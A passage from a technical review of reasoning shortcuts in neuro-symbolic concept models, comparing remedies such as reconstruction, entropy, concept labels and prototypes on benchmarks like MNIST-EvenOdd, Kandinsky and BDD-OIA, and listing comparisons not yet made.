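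All five models did worse under the changed rules. CLIP's lead is hard to interpret because it has no rules to replace with the new ones. The concept scores of the last two models are also uncertain, because a linear classifier may miss a concept that is present in a network's features.

A model can have low collapse and still learn poor concepts. In a smaller experiment on MNMath, the model had to decide whether one equation with a sum and one with a product were true. DPL's collapse was only 1, so it used nearly all ten digits, but it classified only 11% of the digits correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Its label accuracy was 80%, so it hadn't fully learned the task either.

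Another experiment used MNLogic with the XOR of four bits and a separate network for each bit. Over five seeds, DPL predicted 99% of the labels and 51% of the bits correctly, with a standard deviation of only 6 points for the bits. The paper concludes that training prefers neither the correct reading nor the shortcut. With four separate networks, eight maps fit the labels, and six of them flip exactly two bits, which gives a bit accuracy of 50%. All five runs probably flipped two bits, since the spread would have been far larger if some had learned every bit and others had flipped them all. If the eight maps were equally likely, all five runs would flip two bits about a quarter of the time.

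### Several remedies on the same task

Two studies provide most of the direct comparisons for models with fixed rules. The next table compares their concept F1 scores for DPL. The 2023 columns come from Marconato and colleagues' work on reconstruction, entropy and concept labels, and the 2025 columns come from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

| Remedy | EvenOdd, 2023 | EvenOdd, 2025 | Kandinsky, 2025 | BDD-OIA, 2023 | BDD-OIA, 2025 |
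|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 4 | 25 | 39.4 | 8 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Entropy | 0.1 | – | – | 48.1 | – |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | – | – | 60.5 | 11 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 96 | – | 61.7 | – |
| Pretraining on a few labelled examples | – | 55 | 91 | – | 5 |
| Prototypes | – | 96 | 94 | – | 16 |

On BDD-OIA, the same model without any remedy had a concept F1 of 39.4 in one study and 8 in the other. The studies evidently calculate concept F1 differently, so the scores don't show that concept labels (60.5) work better than prototypes (16). The 2023 study also used concept labels for all of its roughly 16,000 training frames, while the 2025 study used them for 126 frames.

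Label scores vary between studies too, and a remedy's improvement means little unless the model without it was trained equally well. LTN without remedies had a label F1 of 98 on MNIST-EvenOdd in 2023 and 66 in the benchmark paper, which used a new implementation. On Kandinsky, DPL trained on labels alone scored 87 in the benchmark paper and 33 in the prototype experiments, where it didn't learn the task at all. The prototypes' 66-point gain in label F1 there is therefore partly due to the failed baseline.

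Remedies help less when the model must also learn the rules, because it can then fit the labels with wrong concepts and wrong rules that compensate for each other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a *joint reasoning shortcut* in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. On a small version of a task where the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd, they count 64 shortcuts with fixed rules and about 100,000 with learned ones. On the full version, DPL with learned rules had a label F1 of 99 and a concept F1 of 7, even after the researchers matched its concepts to the true digits as well as possible. Part of the difficulty comes from the task, since DPL with the correct rules reached a concept F1 of only 43. The researchers didn't apply the remedies to that model. With learned rules, concept labels improved both the concepts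 and the rules. Adding entropy, reconstruction and contrastive learning, alone or together, gave no further gain, except that contrastive learning reduced collapse. The researchers also trained a concept-bottleneck model on data that never paired an even first digit with an odd second one. Its label F1 on the missing pairs was 1 without extra supervision, 40 with concept labels for all examples, and 97 when it also learned the rules from the true concepts.

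### What each remedy removes and what it costs

The next table covers the remedies from all the earlier cases. "Wrong names" means relabelling shortcuts. The last column lists only tests with fixed rules.

| Remedy | Provably removes | Leaves | Needs | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Merged concepts, if the style variables contain no concept information | Wrong names | A decoder | LTN's label F1 fell from 98 to 76 on MNIST-EvenOdd | Parity, MNIST-EvenOdd |
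| One network shared by all objects | Errors that depend on the other objects | Wrong names that preserve every label, errors on incomplete data | Separate objects of the same type | None reported | Parity, digit addition |
| Second task | Maps that break the second rule | Maps that fit both rules | A second label | No loss on MNIST-AddMul | MNIST-AddMul |
| Extra rules | Maps that break the new rule | Maps that fit it | An expert | Unknown | – |
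| Batch entropy | Nothing | Wrong names, if the concepts are equally frequent | No annotation | LTN's label F1 fell from 98 to 82 on MNIST-EvenOdd | MNIST-EvenOdd, BDD-OIA |
| Smoothing | Completely certain shortcuts | Shortcuts with some uncertainty | A limit on certainty | Conflicts with reconstruction and concept labels | Digit addition, with abduction |
| Contrastive learning | Nothing | Wrong names | Alterations that preserve the concepts | Little computation, effect on accuracy unknown | – |
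| Clustering first | Nothing | Wrong names, unless the labels contain the names | Clusters that match the concepts | An extra training stage | – |
| Pseudo-labels by abduction | Nothing | Shortcuts that already fit the labels | A good rule for choosing among combinations | A search for every example | Digit addition, driving images |
| Concept labels | Errors on labelled combinations | Errors on other combinations, in a joint extractor | From one label to every combination, depending on the design | DPL's label F1 fell from 71 to 68 on BDD-OIA | MNIST-EvenOdd, BDD-OIA |
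| Prototypes | Errors on labelled concepts, if concepts form separate clusters | Errors where clusters overlap | One or a few labelled examples per concept | DPL's label accuracy fell from 77% to 63% on BDD-OIA | MNIST-EvenOdd, Sudoku, Kandinsky, BDD-OIA |
| Labels from a vision-language model | Nothing | Shortcuts that match the model's errors | Precise descriptions of the concepts | About 338,000 questions for BDD-OIA | – |

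Marconato and colleagues suggest choosing a remedy based on the problem. For a model that collapses its concepts, they recommend entropy, contrastive learning or reconstruction, followed by renaming the learned concepts. If the model must work under new rules, they recommend concept labels for the distinctions that matter most. For example, separating red lights from pedestrians matters more than separating red lights from stop signs, which may be harmless to confuse. This advice is based on what each remedy does in theory, and nobody has tested it by comparing the remedies on a common task. If shortcuts remain, ensembles and diffusion models can indicate uncertainty about the affected concepts, but they don't remove the shortcuts.

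### Objects, data and inference

Three differences between the cases affect how well the remedies work. The first is whether the network receives separate objects or a whole scene. With fixed rules, every remedy that raised concept F1 above 90 did so on separate digits or shapes. Prototypes worked on both digits and shapes but helped little on whole driving frames.

The second difference is whether the training data contain all combinations of concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, adding one more kind of pair would remove every shortcut. On XOR, the data already contain every combination, so more examples can't help.

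Complete data can still be unbalanced. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe a task from Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) in which the label is the larger of two digits. If all 100 pairs are equally frequent, 19 have the label 9 and only one has the label 0, which is the only label that determines both digits. An average score over all digits can hide the effects of this imbalance.

The third difference is how the method connects the rules to the network. DPL uses exact inference, while SL and LTN use a penalty. Remedies rank differently under the three methods. On MNIST-EvenOdd, entropy alone helped LTN but not DPL, and repeated pretraining helped SL far more than LTN. Takemura and Inoue also conclude that this connection is critical.

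The method also affects what a count of zero shortcuts guarantees. The counts cover only maps that give one definite answer for each input. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if no such shortcut exists, no uncertain shortcut, which spreads probability over several answers, exists either, provided the inference step meets a condition called *extremality*. This condition requires that splitting probability between two concept combinations with different labels never makes a label more likely than the better of the two combinations would alone. DPL meets it. A network that gives (4,6) and (4,8) a probability of 50% each predicts the sums 10 and 12 with 50% each, while choosing one pair would make its sum certain. For methods that violate the condition, such as some forms of fuzzy logic, uncertain shortcuts may remain even after every definite one is removed.

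### Which comparisons are missing

A table in the survey by Marconato and colleagues records how ten strategies performed on digit addition, Kandinsky, CLEVR (the family of scenes that includes CLE4EVR) and BDD-OIA. A tick means that the strategy prevented all shortcuts. Of the 40 cells, nine contain a tick, five a cross and 26 a question mark, which means that the strategy has not been evaluated on that benchmark. Knowledge editing, smoothing and contrastive learning have question marks for all four benchmarks. On BDD-OIA, concept labels, prototypes, abductive pseudo-labels and entropy have crosses, and the other six strategies have question marks.

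Some cells conflict with the experiments described earlier. Entropy and separate processing of objects have question marks for digit addition, although the 2023 study tested both. Reconstruction has a tick for digit addition, although it left DPL's concept F1 at 0.1 on MNIST-EvenOdd. Prototypes have a tick for CLEVR, but *Right for the Right Reasons* used MNIST-EvenOdd, Kandinsky and BDD-OIA. The digit addition column also combines full addition, where a shared network has no shortcuts, with MNIST-EvenOdd, where it has 35, so a single mark can't describe both.

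*Right for the Right Reasons* claims that reconstruction and entropy fail on harder tasks like those in rsbench. The results for MNIST-EvenOdd support this, but the survey lists no test of either remedy on Kandinsky or CLEVR. Both should fail on Kandinsky according to the renaming argument, because all 72 maps found above have the same reconstruction loss and, if colours and shapes are equally frequent, the same entropy.

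With fixed rules, several comparisons are therefore not yet possible:

- **Contrastive learning with reconstruction or entropy.** The only experiment with all three used learned rules.
- **A second task with concept labels.** No study has measured which one removes more shortcuts for the same annotation effort.
- **Machine labels with human labels.** The published comparisons use learned layers instead of fixed rules.
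- **Prototypes with abductive learning.** Both have worked on digits, but on different training sets, and the results on driving images use different measures.

SDD-OIA could also help explain why concept labels lowered DPL's label F1 on BDD-OIA. SDD-OIA's concept annotations are complete, so if concept labels lowered DPL's label F1 there too, missing annotations couldn't be the whole explanation. The benchmark paper gives concept labels only to the concept-bottleneck model, so it doesn't test this.
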